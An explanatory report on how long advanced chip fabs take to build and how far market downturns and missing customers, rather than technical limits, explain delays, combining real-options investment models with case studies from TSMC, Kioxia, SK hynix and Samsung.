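# Market downturns and missing customers as causes of chip-factory delays

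## How a fab is built, and where its owner can slow it down

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that are each cut into many chips. An advanced fab takes years to build and costs more than $20 billion. Companies usually announce an opening date long before the building exists, and they postpone many of those dates. Intel, the American chipmaker, announced a fab in Ohio in 2022 and planned to open it in 2025. TrendForce, a market research firm, later reported that the opening had moved to the end of 2026. The fab is now due in 2030 or 2031.

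By Intel's dates, one fab in Ohio would take eight or nine years. But Intel chose to slow the work for part of that time, so those dates may be poor evidence of how fast anyone can build a fab.

Lead time is the time from a stated starting point, such as groundbreaking, to volume production. Demand delay is any time the owner adds because it does not expect to sell the output profitably. Technical delay is any delay that arises because the work cannot physically, legally or technically go faster. Pacing means deliberately slowing or pausing work that could go faster. The technical minimum is the lead time that would remain if the owner were certain of selling everything and spent accordingly, and it is hard to observe.

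That minimum matters especially to people who study the future of AI. Some of them expect a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement and economic growth far beyond historical rates. AI runs on chips, so the pace at which companies can add fabs would limit how much AI the world could run. Fab capacity is already a limit to some extent. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and during its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan told its managers that their customers were calling wafers the biggest constraint. A forecaster who uses past lead times in a takeoff scenario also includes any delays that fab owners chose.

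### Site and permits

Few places suit a fab. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) lists what a site needs: a large plot of land with little seismic activity, about five million gallons of water a day, reliable electricity, skilled workers nearby, an international airport, and nearby space for gas and chemical suppliers. A leading-edge fab can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes.

Then the company needs permits. In the United States it has to satisfy federal, state and local authorities, whose powers sometimes overlap. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* describes the process as slow and expensive. A 2017 White House report that VerWey cites found that air-quality permits could take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, allows 14 to 20 months for permits and design together in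 the United States and 10 to 18 months in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

An owner can stop at this stage at little cost, because land is cheap compared with the machines that will go on it, and a permitted site goes out of date more slowly than a machine. Intel stopped at this stage with its planned German fab. Gelsinger (2024), in *A message from Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger*, announced a pause of about two years in Germany and Poland.

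A company can also do this work early and keep the result until it needs it. Chipmakers often buy more land than they need at first, and TSMC has bought a second large plot in Arizona for later fabs. Singapore's government offers plots that already have power and roads. Permits can also approve changes in advance. One for an Intel fab in Oregon covered 150 to 200 equipment and process changes, which saved the company hundreds of business days.

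### Shell, cleanroom and utilities

Construction begins with the shell, the building before its cleanroom is fitted out or its machines are installed. The cleanroom is the filtered, climate-controlled space where the machines will work. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical fab with four levels, three of which support the cleanroom.

Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at Exyte, said in a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest in 2025 that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work, 83,000 tons of steel reinforcement and 5,600 miles of cable, and that its cleanroom can cover 40,000 square metres.

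Exyte puts construction at 24 months in both the United States and Europe. Its total, from permits and design to the first wafers, is 38 months for the United States and 34 for Europe, so the whole difference arises before construction starts. Taiwan is much faster, and Blaschitz showed a very large fab there that took about 20 months. American crews do not build around the clock, and Taiwanese contractors have so much practice that their drawings leave out about half of what Western drawings include.

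Exyte's figures put the facility at $4 billion to $6 billion of a total cost above $20 billion, or between a fifth and a third. VerWey's range is 20 to 40 percent. Both estimates seem to include the cleanroom and utilities as well as the structure, in which case the bare shell costs even less.

The cost of a pause depends on when it comes. Stopping halfway is awkward, especially in the United States, where McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* found that few builders had experience of such projects and that chipmakers were competing with housebuilders for electricians. An owner who sends a crew home may struggle to get it back. Mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems were also arriving late, even when the buyer had ordered well ahead and the supplier had confirmed the order. Once the roof and walls are up, though, the building can stand empty for years. Waiting becomes more expensive after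 the cleanroom is fitted out, because its fans, filters and cooling need power and maintenance whether or not the fab makes anything.

### Tools

Most of the money goes on tools, the industry's term for a fab's production machines. Exyte's total, minus the cost of the facility, is at least $14 billion, most of it for some 2,000 tools. Each tool needs around 50 connections to power, water, gases and other services. Intel's explainer describes a $10 billion fab with 1,200 tools. An extreme-ultraviolet machine, which prints the finest patterns, is shipped in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

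The spending therefore comes late. Moor Insights & Strategy's *Intel's Leading-Edge Buildout* (2026) shows this sequence at Intel, where spending on tools has been rising as spending on buildings falls. Money spent on tools is also harder to recover. Owners depreciate tools on a fixed schedule, so an idle tool costs about as much in depreciation as a busy one. An analyst on TSMC's April call, for example, expected machines that started work in late 2022 to be fully depreciated by 2027.

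The natural point for an owner to pause is after finishing the shell and before ordering tools. Intel made this a policy in 2022 under the name Smart Capital. According to eeNews Europe's *Intel sees fall in 2022, pulls back on capex* (2022), the company would build shells first because they had the longest lead time but made up a relatively small part of the investment. It would add equipment when its products were ready, the market was favourable and customers had committed. An outsider therefore cannot conclude from an empty Intel shell that construction has gone wrong.

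The decisive step is ordering the tools, which happens well before they are delivered. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Wendell Huang said that the company works with toolmakers well in advance, in good times and bad, and foresaw no bottlenecks. By October, Huang was describing the supply of tools as tight, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of that month's earnings call. An owner who leaves a shell empty until demand arrives may find every other chipmaker ordering the same machines, in which case a pause that began as a choice continues as a technical delay.

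TSMC's second fab in Arizona gives some idea of how much work an empty building still needs. Construction was complete by April 2026. In October workers were moving in and installing tools, and TSMC expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, a slight advance on its earlier target of the second half of that year. That schedule puts at least 14 months between the finished building and volume production, even though TSMC was short of capacity and trying to hurry.

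### Why a foundry needs customers first

A foundry is a company, or part of one, that makes chips designed by others. TSMC is the largest. Intel has mostly made its own chips and is trying to build up a foundry business as well.

A company that designs its own chips can fill a fab with its own products, if they sell, but a foundry depends on orders from other companies, which cannot switch to it at short notice. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in July 2026 that choosing a foundry is not like "buying milk from 7-Eleven". The customer has to learn the technology, try it out on test chips and then work with the foundry while it prepares capacity and raises output. Wei said the whole process takes about five years. A foundry that buys tools for a fab before it has customers could leave very expensive machines idle for much of that time.

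Foundries therefore look for an anchor customer, a buyer whose committed orders are large enough to justify equipping a fab. Up to its 18A node, or generation of chipmaking process, Intel could earn a reasonable return by making only its own products. For the next node, 14A, it also needed "a meaningful external customer" because capital costs were rising, according to Intel's *2Q2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Later that year, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said the company would be ready to build "when customer demand materializes", Manufacturing Dive reported.

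### Qualification and ramp

Once the tools are installed, engineers have to qualify the fab before its owner can sell chips from it. They run trial wafers, adjust the machines and show that the chips work reliably. For a new node this can take about a year. TSMC plans to start risk production of its A14 process in 2027 and volume production in 2028. In risk production, a company makes wafers before the process is fully proven. A copy of a fab that already runs the same process should take less time to qualify.

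The fab then enters the ramp, the period in which it raises its output and its share of working chips to normal levels. Wei says this takes one to two years. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered volume production at the end of 2025 and brought in 3 percent of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third.

Both stages add little to the construction cost but reduce profits. Huang expected the 2-nanometre ramp to cut TSMC's gross margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026. The older 3-nanometre process, in production since late 2022, was only then reaching the company's average margin.

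A pause at this point is expensive because the owner has already bought tools and hired staff. The owner can still, at little cost, leave part of the cleanroom empty and order the remaining tools later. A fab can therefore open on time but take years to reach its planned capacity.

### How long the whole takes

Wei said on TSMC's April 2026 call that "it takes two to three years to build a new fab. No shortcuts." Ramping it up takes another one to two years. The two to three years must include installing the machines, since the ramp cannot begin without them. A new fab therefore takes three to five years from the start of building to reach normal output.

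Wei was answering a question about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a chip factory, and had an obvious interest in making a rival's project sound slow. But the estimate also applied to TSMC, which was turning away business because it lacked capacity and would have gained from building faster.

In July Wei gave a larger number, five to seven years, which covers developing a new process such as A14, building the capacity for it and ramping it up. A company adding another fab for a process that already works can skip the development, as TSMC is doing with its extra 3-nanometre fabs.

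Other published figures differ partly because they start and stop at different points.

| Source | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerWey, 635 new fabs worldwide, 1990–2020 | Start of construction | Start of production | 682 days on average |
| VerWey, US fabs, 2010–2020 | Start of construction | Start of production | 918 days on average |
| Exyte, in Semiconductor Digest, US fabs | Permits and design | Start of wafer production | 38 months |
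| Wei, April 2026 | Start of building | Fab ready to ramp | 2–3 years |
| Wei, April 2026 | Start of building | End of ramp | 3–5 years |
| Wei, July 2026 | Start of process development | High-volume production | 5–7 years |

VerWey's averages come from the largest sample, but they do not measure the technical minimum. They include every fab that reached production by the end of 2020, including any whose owners slowed them down, which raises the averages. They exclude projects that their owners had abandoned or not yet finished by then, which lowers them.

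The American figures are especially hard to interpret. The average time, counted from the start of construction, rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Time spent obtaining permits before construction cannot explain that increase, although VerWey attributes part of the country's slowness to permitting. The later average covers only 22 fabs, so a few slow ones could have raised it considerably. Larger and more complicated fabs, builders out of practice and owners in no hurry could each have added months, but the start and end dates alone are not enough to separate these causes.

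## Why a company waits to finish a fab

Some owners have good reason to wait, because a company that equips a fab before demand weakens has spent most of its money on machines it cannot keep busy. But if demand turns out to be strong, a company that waited loses sales, perhaps to a rival. Which mistake costs more depends largely on how much of the spending remains and how quickly the company could catch up later.

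### Fixed costs and idle machines

Most of a fab's costs stay the same however much it produces. If an owner pays $15 billion for tools and depreciates them evenly over five years, it records $3 billion of that price as a cost each year. At 300,000 wafers a year, each wafer carries $10,000 of depreciation. At half that output, each carries $20,000. Customers will not pay more to cover the difference, and in a slump they usually pay less.

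TSMC has recently seen the opposite effect. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose by 3.8 percentage points in 2025 to 59.9 percent, mainly because its fabs were fuller and it had cut costs. During TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Huang said that price rises in the last few years had only just covered inflation in tools, materials and labour. Huang then listed other reasons for the company's high profits, starting with high utilisation, the proportion of capacity in use. Idle capacity also becomes more expensive with each new node, because capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more at 2 nanometres than at 3, and TSMC expects it to cost even more at the A14 node.

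Depreciation is a reason to hesitate before buying tools. Once a company has bought them, the money is spent whether or not they run, so the company does better to keep the fab running as long as the price of each extra wafer covers its materials, power and labour. A company that overestimates demand may therefore spend years selling wafers at prices too low to recover what it spent on the fab.

A company that sells its chipmaking tools in a downturn recovers little of what it paid for them. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a steel plant. Another steelmaker could buy it, but if demand for steel has fallen, the plant is worth little to any steelmaker. Chipmaking tools lose resale value in the same way, although a large company may be able to reuse them itself. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre wafers, so misjudging demand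 for one node costs it less than it would a company with a single fab and a single process.

### The value of waiting

Pindyck argued that when an owner can postpone a project but cannot undo it, the chance to wait and see what happens is worth something, and going ahead gives it up. For such projects, he argued, the rule business students learn is wrong. That rule is to invest when a project's expected earnings, discounted to today's money, exceed its cost.

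Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10 percent, building today is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386, even though the owner misses the first year's sales. Waiting is better even for an owner who does not mind risk. The right to build later works like a call option, a contract that lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, and building uses up that option.

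*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) calculates how much a project should be worth before its owner stops waiting and invests, when the project's value changes at random. With an interest rate of 2 percent, no expected growth and a standard deviation of about 14 percent a year, less than the stock market's, the owner should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the owner expects the value to shrink by 5 percent a year, the threshold drops to 1.2 times the cost. The lower figure is probably more accurate for a fab, because chip processes age and competitors catch up. But the paper assumes that the owner can build instantly, which no fab owner can do.

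Majd and Pindyck (1985) dropped that assumption in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*. Their project costs $6 million, and the owner can spend at most $1 million a year. Each payment buys the right to make the next one, and the owner can stop or resume at any time. In their main case, the owner should start only if a finished factory would be worth at least $11 million today, about twice the spending's present value of $5.65 million. Part of that gap is the earnings the owner misses during six years of construction. Subtracting those earnings lowers the threshold to about $7.7 million, which is still more than the present value of the spending.

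The threshold for continuing falls as construction advances, because only the remaining cost matters. With $3 million left to spend, the owner should carry on if a finished factory would be worth $5.2 million, even though it should not have started building at that value. In a fab, however, the cheapest stage, the shell, comes first. An owner who has finished it still has perhaps three-quarters of the cost ahead, so it needs almost as much confidence to order the tools as to commit to the whole fab. The assumption that stopping costs nothing is nearly true for a finished, empty shell, but not for a half-built one.

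Majd and Pindyck also found that doubling the maximum pace of work, from $0.5 million to $1 million a year, added almost $1 million to their project's value when a finished factory was worth $10 million. It added about $2.8 million when a finished factory was worth $15 million. An owner that expects strong demand can therefore justify paying much more for overtime, extra crews or early deliveries.

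The evidence from actual investment is mixed. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found that uncertainty reduced investment by American manufacturing firms, as these theories predict. Majd and Pindyck themselves found no statistically significant link between stock market volatility and total investment.

### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to a fab. In rough figures, suppose a company can build a shell for $5 billion and equip it for $15 billion. The output will be worth $35 billion if demand is high and $8 billion if demand is low, and the company will learn which in a year. Its discount rate is 10 percent, and p is the chance of high demand.

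If the company commits to the whole fab now, the expected value in billions of dollars is 35p + 8(1 − p) − 20, or 27p − 12. This is positive when p is above 44 percent, and under the ordinary rule the company would then go ahead.

Alternatively, the company can build only the shell and decide about the tools next year. If demand is high, it will spend $15 billion on tools to get $35 billion, a gain of $20 billion that is worth $18.2 billion today. If demand is low, it will leave the shell empty, because the tools would bring in only $8 billion. This plan is worth about 18.2p − 5.

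Building only the shell is the better of these two plans unless the company puts p above about 79 percent, which would make high demand nearly four times as likely as low demand. Equipping a fab that then meets low demand wastes $7 billion. Waiting a year to equip a fab that then meets high demand costs about $1.8 billion, because the company still makes its $20 billion gain, but a year later.

If p is 60 percent, for example, committing is worth $4.2 billion and building only the shell is worth $5.9 billion. The company would finish the shell and stop, even though the project is profitable and nothing has gone wrong on the site. If p were 100 percent, committing would be worth $15 billion and building only the shell $13.2 billion, so the company would have no reason to pause.

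The 79 percent threshold depends heavily on the figures used. If the company had other uses for the tools, so that the fab was worth $12 billion even with low demand, the threshold would fall to 62 percent. If high demand made the output worth $50 billion instead of $35 billion, the threshold would fall to 69 percent.

The company could also do what Pindyck's widget maker does and build nothing for a year. If demand then proved high, it would spend $20 billion to get $35 billion. That plan is worth 13.6p, more than the shell plan at every value of p, so on these figures the company should not build the shell early. An early shell makes sense only if starting a year late from bare land would lose the company more than a year's interest.

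### When a latecomer misses the boom

A company that starts from bare land when demand jumps probably loses more, because it will have no finished fab for two to three years. By then prices may have fallen, and customers may have designed their next chips for another company's process.

In their 1996 article *Investment Lags*, the economists Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange found that when a project takes long enough to build, more uncertainty can make a company invest sooner. Greater uncertainty means bigger booms as well as deeper slumps. The company can limit its losses in a slump by abandoning the project, but it will profit from a boom only if it started building beforehand.

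Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, later found a similar result for a company resembling an electricity supplier, which has to keep up with unpredictable demand and loses money both when it runs short and when its plants stand idle. When a plant took one year to build, more uncertainty made the company wait longer and then build a bigger plant. When it took eight years, the effect almost disappeared, and under plausible assumptions it slightly reversed. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworked the 1996 model and found that with long delays, some uncertainty increases investment, while a lot reduces it.

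A fab takes two to three years to build, which falls between the one-year and eight-year plants, so these models do not show whether uncertainty should hasten or delay it. In the electricity model, the company cannot raise its prices to reduce demand. TSMC has chosen a similar restraint. Wei said in July that the company would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive it. But an electricity supplier pays heavily for a shortage, whereas a chipmaker whose customers have few alternatives can let them wait and still prosper. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, when it was well short of capacity. A company with strong rivals has more to lose by being late.

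### Building the shell early

Building a shell in advance removes much of the disadvantage of starting late, for perhaps a quarter of the cost of a fab. Suppose the company in the example would lose $10 billion of the $35 billion by starting a year late from bare land, because it would miss part of the boom. Suppose also that it would lose nothing if it already had a shell. Waiting a year before building anything is then worth only about 4.5p. The table gives the value of each plan in billions of dollars.

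| Chance of high demand | Commit to the whole fab now | Build the shell now, decide on tools next year | Start nothing for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −3.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 12.3 | 11.4 | 4.1 |

The company should start nothing below about 37 percent, build the shell and wait between 37 and 79 percent, and commit above 79 percent. An early shell lets the company avoid buying the tools if demand disappoints and open fairly soon if demand holds up. It also shortens the time left to finish the project, and in the models, waiting is most clearly the better choice for projects that are quick to complete.

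The shell can be worth building even when the whole fab looks like a bad investment. At a p of 40 percent, committing to the whole fab would lose $1.2 billion on average, but building the shell is worth $2.3 billion. Majd and Pindyck describe earlier work by Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman that reached a similar conclusion about research projects, because their early stages produce information. A shell lets its owner wait for news about the chip market without falling so far behind, though building it reveals little about that market.

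Intel adopted this approach openly with Smart Capital, and TSMC does something similar outside Taiwan. By January 2026 TSMC had started building its second fab in Japan, but Wei said that which technology it would use and how fast production would ramp up would depend on customers and market conditions. By July TSMC's plans for Japan included a 3-nanometre fab, which Wei wanted to bring into production as fast as possible.

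Even with a shell, a company cannot respond at once. TSMC reported in January 2026 that the building for its second Arizona fab was finished, but it did not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027. Tools may also be scarce when the company needs them, and Wei said in July that TSMC was paying inflated prices. If such delays make the owner of an empty shell lose $5 billion from the boom, the threshold for committing to the whole fab from the start falls from 79 percent to about 52 percent.

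Building the shell early can also lose money. In the example, low demand makes the whole $5 billion worthless. An actual owner can usually wait for the market to recover, but loses the return it could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. At 10 percent a year, a shell that stands empty for three years costs about $1.7 billion in lost returns, plus upkeep.

### How TSMC judges demand

All these calculations need a value for p, which can only be estimated. A real company also doesn't learn what demand will be on a fixed date, as the company in the example does. In January 2026 Wei said that the year's capital spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. TSMC was spending to meet demand in 2028 and 2029. Waiting until 2027 would have given it a better forecast of demand in those years, but still only a forecast, so waiting is less valuable than in the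 example.

TSMC had just announced a budget of $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026, up from $40.9 billion in 2025, when an analyst asked whether AI demand might be a bubble. Wei said he was "very nervous" about it and that investing so much without care would be "a big disaster". He had spent the previous three or four months talking to TSMC's customers and to the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances and found them "very rich". TSMC also looked at whether new data centres would have enough electricity, server racks and cooling equipment, since a shortage of any of these would leave its chips unused.

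By July the company had raised its budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, partly because demand had grown and partly because tools cost more. Wei was still discounting what customers said. Wei told analysts that each customer tells the truth as it sees it, but "all the truth together is not a truth", and said this was because chief executives have to be aggressive. Two customers can also forecast the same sale. If two chip designers each sincerely expect to supply 60 percent of the processors for one cloud company's data centres, a foundry that builds enough capacity for both will build too much. During a shortage, customers have another reason to forecast high, because a forecast costs them far less than an unused fab would cost TSMC.

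So TSMC makes its own estimate. It compares the customers' figures with a forecast for the whole market and checks how far the data centres have progressed, including their buildings, locations and racks. Wei said the purpose was to make sure that TSMC's chips would not end up in storage. This method would catch a customer that ordered chips for data centres that nobody was building. It is less useful for judging demand in 2029, because most of the data centres that will need chips then do not exist yet. Wei expected demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030 but was "not very sure" whether it would dip before then.

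TSMC is also cautious about giving dates. In July it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. When two analysts asked when it would spend the money, Wei answered that the schedule depended on the market and on customers' demand. He said TSMC was moving as fast as it could and had a plan, but no firm timetable. TSMC left the schedule open even though Wei described the gap between demand and supply as "very big".

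These remarks alone do not show how strict TSMC's planning is, since executives have reason to sound careful in front of investors, but its spending record suggests that the caution is real. TSMC spent about $30 billion a year on capital investment in 2023 and 2024, and began to raise the figure only in 2025. Because fabs take so long to build, much of its 2026 capacity came from decisions made in those two years. Spending more then would probably have eased the later shortage, but it would also have left TSMC with more idle machines if the AI boom had faded.

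## Fabs slowed by market downturns

TSMC's restraint in 2023 and 2024 followed a slump that began in mid-2022. During the pandemic, people had bought so many phones and computers that chips ran short, and chipmakers announced new fabs to catch up. Demand then fell while many of those fabs were still planned or under construction. Blanchard and Wu (2022) pointed to high inflation, rising interest rates and Covid lockdowns in China as causes. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, put worldwide chip sales at $527 billion in 2023, 8 percent less than in 2022. Memory sales fell by nearly 30 percent.

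In early October 2022, Patel (2022) wrote in *Semiconductor Fab Buildout Delays* that conditions in the industry had reversed within a few months. He was tracking 112 planned or continuing expansions and had heard of slowdowns at TSMC, Intel, Samsung, Micron and SK hynix, among others.

### From falling prices to empty shells

Memory makers see a downturn first in their prices. Memory chips from different companies are nearly interchangeable, so when buyers have too many in stock, sellers undercut each other. Contract prices for DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, fell by about a fifth in the first quarter of 2023 alone. That quarter, the South Korean memory maker SK hynix lost 2.6 trillion won on revenue of about 5.1 trillion, according to Mobile World Live.

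A foundry's prices move less, and a slump affects it mainly through lost orders. At the start of 2022, TSMC's customers were still giving it very high forecasts. In October, on the *Q3 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022), Wei warned that the company's 7-nanometre capacity would be less fully used than in the previous three years, probably until the middle of 2023. Most of his phone and PC customers used that node or its 6-nanometre variant, and some customers' new products were also late. When an analyst asked why TSMC had not foreseen this, Wei said that the customers themselves had not known two quarters earlier.

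Owners of half-empty fabs have little reason to buy more machines, so they cut their capital budgets next. Micron, the American memory maker, cut its 2023 budget by 30 percent to $8 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *TSMC lowers 2022 capital spending target to $36B* (2022). In July 2022, SK hynix was considering a cut of about a quarter, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix puts $3.3 billion factory plan on hold amid global uncertainty* (2022). In October it announced a cut of more than half. TSMC had planned to spend between $40 billion and $44 billion in 2022. In July it said it would spend near the bottom of that range, and in October it said about $36 billion.

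Only half of TSMC's October cut was a response to weaker demand, and Huang attributed the other half to late deliveries from toolmakers. TSMC could not make as many 3-nanometre chips as customers wanted, partly because it was still waiting for machines, and it expected its 3-nanometre capacity to stay fully used throughout 2023. In the same month, it had more 7-nanometre tools than it needed. A budget cut is therefore weak evidence that low demand delayed a fab, unless the company says what the cut consists of.

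The cut delays a particular site when the owner postpones tools, leaves a shell empty or puts off a start. Companies do not always go through these steps in order. A cautious one may put off a start while its fabs still have work and it is still profitable, as SK hynix did in June 2022.

### TSMC in Kaohsiung

TSMC announced in November 2021 that it would build a chip plant in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan. Euronews (2021) reported that the plant would make 7-nanometre chips and older 28-nanometre ones, with construction starting in 2022 and production in 2024.

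In October 2022 Wei told investors that TSMC had "adjusted" the 7-nanometre part of the plan. A month later he said at a public event that the company was postponing it because of weak demand for chips in phones and computers, as Taipei Times (2022) reported. Postponement costs least at that stage. The 28-nanometre fab was to go ahead on schedule and might grow. TSMC also kept to its schedules for Arizona, Nanjing in China and Kumamoto in Japan, none of which depended on the 7-nanometre node.

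The 7-nanometre fab never restarted. At the end of 2022, TSMC (2022) still planned to put its 2-nanometre fabs in Hsinchu and central Taiwan, but in August 2023 it confirmed that Kaohsiung would make 2-nanometre chips too. The first machines arrived on 26 November 2024, according to Taiwan News. The 2-nanometre process entered volume production at the end of 2025, with Kaohsiung as one of its two main sites. TrendForce reported plans for five fabs there.

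The starting date is less certain. TSMC's timeline, which SemiWiki reproduced, has construction of the Kaohsiung fab beginning in October 2022, but Taipei Times wrote in November that TSMC had not yet broken ground on either of its projects in the city. TSMC may be counting early site work as construction. The project was not yet a 2-nanometre fab in October 2022.

TSMC's Kaohsiung site slipped from 2024 to the end of 2025, but that gap is a poor measure of delay because the fab that opened was not the one TSMC had announced. TSMC confirmed the new plan in August 2023, when some of the groundwork was already done, and the site reached volume production about 28 months later. That is within the two to three years that Wei gives for building a fab.

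### Tools that arrived too early

By September 2023 TSMC had told its major suppliers to delay deliveries of some high-end equipment, according to a Reuters story that Business Day published as *TSMC urges delay in chip equipment deliveries amid demand fears* (2023). The reasons given were cost control and growing caution about demand, and the suppliers expected the delay to be short. In the autumn of 2022 TSMC had been complaining that its tools were late.

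The story comes from two unnamed sources. TSMC declined to comment on what it called "market rumour", but referred Reuters to Wei's remarks in July about weaker economic conditions and a slow recovery in China. TSMC's finances were also consistent with the story. BusinessLIVE's version of the report, *TSMC urges ‘delay in chip equipment deliveries’ amid demand fears* (2023), said that TSMC expected its 2023 sales to fall by 10 percent and its capital spending to be near the bottom of a range of $32 billion to $36 billion. TSMC ended up spending slightly less than $32 billion.

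The timing, more than a year after the slump began, makes sense if TSMC had ordered the machines during the boom and they were only now ready to ship. A fab owner that orders far ahead can end up taking delivery during a downturn.

TSMC's July 2023 forecast also cited uncertainty about the AI market. Although the company had unusually good information about the chip market, it did not yet know that it would run short of AI chips.

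This pause had no clear end. TSMC's capital spending did not rise until 2025, so deliveries probably recovered gradually. It is also unclear which fabs went without machines. TSMC's first fab in Arizona was already late, so TSMC may not yet have been able to install some of them.

Construction seems to have suffered less than equipment. According to TrendForce, TSMC vice president T.S. Chang said in 2025 that the company had built an average of five fabs a year from 2021 to 2024, up from three a year from 2017 to 2020. That average could include a slow 2023, but TSMC did not stop building.

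### Kioxia's second fab at Kitakami

The Japanese company Kioxia makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. In April 2022, it held a groundbreaking ceremony for a second fab at Kitakami, in northern Japan (S&P Global, *Memory solutions specialist KIOXIA begins construction of new fabrication facility in Japan*, 2022). The building was due in 2023. In October 2022, with flash prices falling, Kioxia cut the number of wafers it started in its existing fabs by about 30 percent.

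Kioxia finished the new building in July 2024, at least half a year late. Kioxia (2024) then said that demand was recovering and that it would invest gradually while watching the market. It planned to start operations in autumn 2025 and did so that September. By then, Kioxia (2025) was presenting the fab as a response to demand from AI, but Asia Electronics Industry's *Kioxia, Sandisk New IC Fab to Meet Demand in AI* reported that capacity would rise in stages with the market and that meaningful output would begin only in the first half of 2026.

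Kioxia adjusted the pace of this project throughout, so there is no single stop and restart to measure. The company explicitly tied its spending on tools to the market. The reason for the building's delay is less clear. Kioxia probably slowed construction deliberately, because it was already idling a third of its flash capacity and had no use for another cleanroom in 2023. But an ordinary construction delay would have done the company no harm and would look the same to outsiders.

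### SK hynix's M17 and M15X

SK hynix planned to build a fab called M17 in Cheongju for about 4.3 trillion won, starting construction in early 2023 and finishing by 2025. Its board met on 29 June 2022 to approve the plan but postponed the decision, according to The Asia Business Daily's *As Economic Uncertainty Grows... SK Hynix Puts Cheongju Plant Expansion on Hold*. At the time, a weak currency was making materials more expensive and flash prices were falling. The board approved M17 in August 2026 with a budget of 19.1 trillion won, as Evertiq's *SK hynix invests $38 billion in chip plants in South Korea* (2026) reported.

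Yet in September 2022, about ten weeks after shelving M17, SK hynix (2022) announced that it would build a different fab, M15X, and start it earlier than planned. Work would begin in October and finish in early 2025, and the company would spend 15 trillion won over five years on the building and equipment. Korean analysts called this a bold bet when people were already talking about a "semiconductor winter".

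SK hynix began building a new fab in October 2022 and suspended construction in April 2023 because of the downturn, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to boost production of advanced DRAMs at new fab* (2024). The company was losing a lot of money at the time, and the building was far from finished.

SK Hynix also waited for some time after the market had begun to recover. In February 2024, Chiang's *SK Hynix reportedly delays M15X factory construction amid industry uncertainty* described the company's memory business as recovering rapidly while the fab was still on hold. The models of the value of waiting predict this kind of caution, since a first good quarter is weak evidence that a recovery will last.

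The board approved the restart on 24 April 2024. The next day SK hynix reported its first quarterly profit since the third quarter of 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics' *SK Hynix announce new South Korean chip fab* (2024). M15X would now make DRAM for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside AI processors. SK hynix expected demand for HBM to grow by more than 60 percent a year, and HBM takes at least twice the fab capacity of ordinary DRAM for the same output. The company set aside 5.3 trillion won for construction, expected to spend more than 20 trillion won in total, and aimed to finish in November 2025.

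SK hynix opened the M15X fab and began moving in tools by 29 October 2025, only a few weeks ahead of its November target. In The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "M15X Opens Ahead of Schedule"* (2025), the company said it was opening early because memory demand was rising faster than it had expected. As the memory shortage of 2026 set in, it opened the second cleanroom about two months ahead of schedule, according to Wang in *SK Hynix reportedly advances M15X ramp, opens second cleanroom ahead of schedule*.

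M15X is the clearest case of a fab slowed by the slump, because the stop and restart are both dated and SK hynix attributed each to the market. The pause lasted a year, but the opening slipped by less than that, from early 2025 to October. Excluding the pause, construction took about 24 months, six before it and eighteen after. SK hynix cited "two years of construction" when it opened the fab. Its original plan had allowed at least 27 months.

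Observers can easily blame the market for too much of a delay, as happened with a third SK hynix project. Shilov (2024), in *Construction of $106B SK hynix Mega Fab Site Moving Along*, wrote that the slump had slowed work at the company's Yongin site and that only 35 percent of the first shell was complete. A month later, SK hynix said that groundwork there was 26 percent complete and slightly ahead of target, and that construction of the first fab would not begin until March 2025. The 35 percent therefore almost certainly referred to site preparation. SK hynix also had to compensate landowners and check the ground for cultural remains, which takes time regardless of the market.

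### Samsung kept building

Samsung, the largest memory maker, kept investing even though it faced the same prices. Han's *"Turning Crisis into Opportunity"... Semiconductor Companies Boost Facility Investment* listed it in September 2022 among the chipmakers that were expanding during the downturn. Its capital spending in 2023 was 53.1 trillion won, the same as in 2022, and about 48 trillion of that went to chips. Its chip division lost almost 15 trillion won in 2023.

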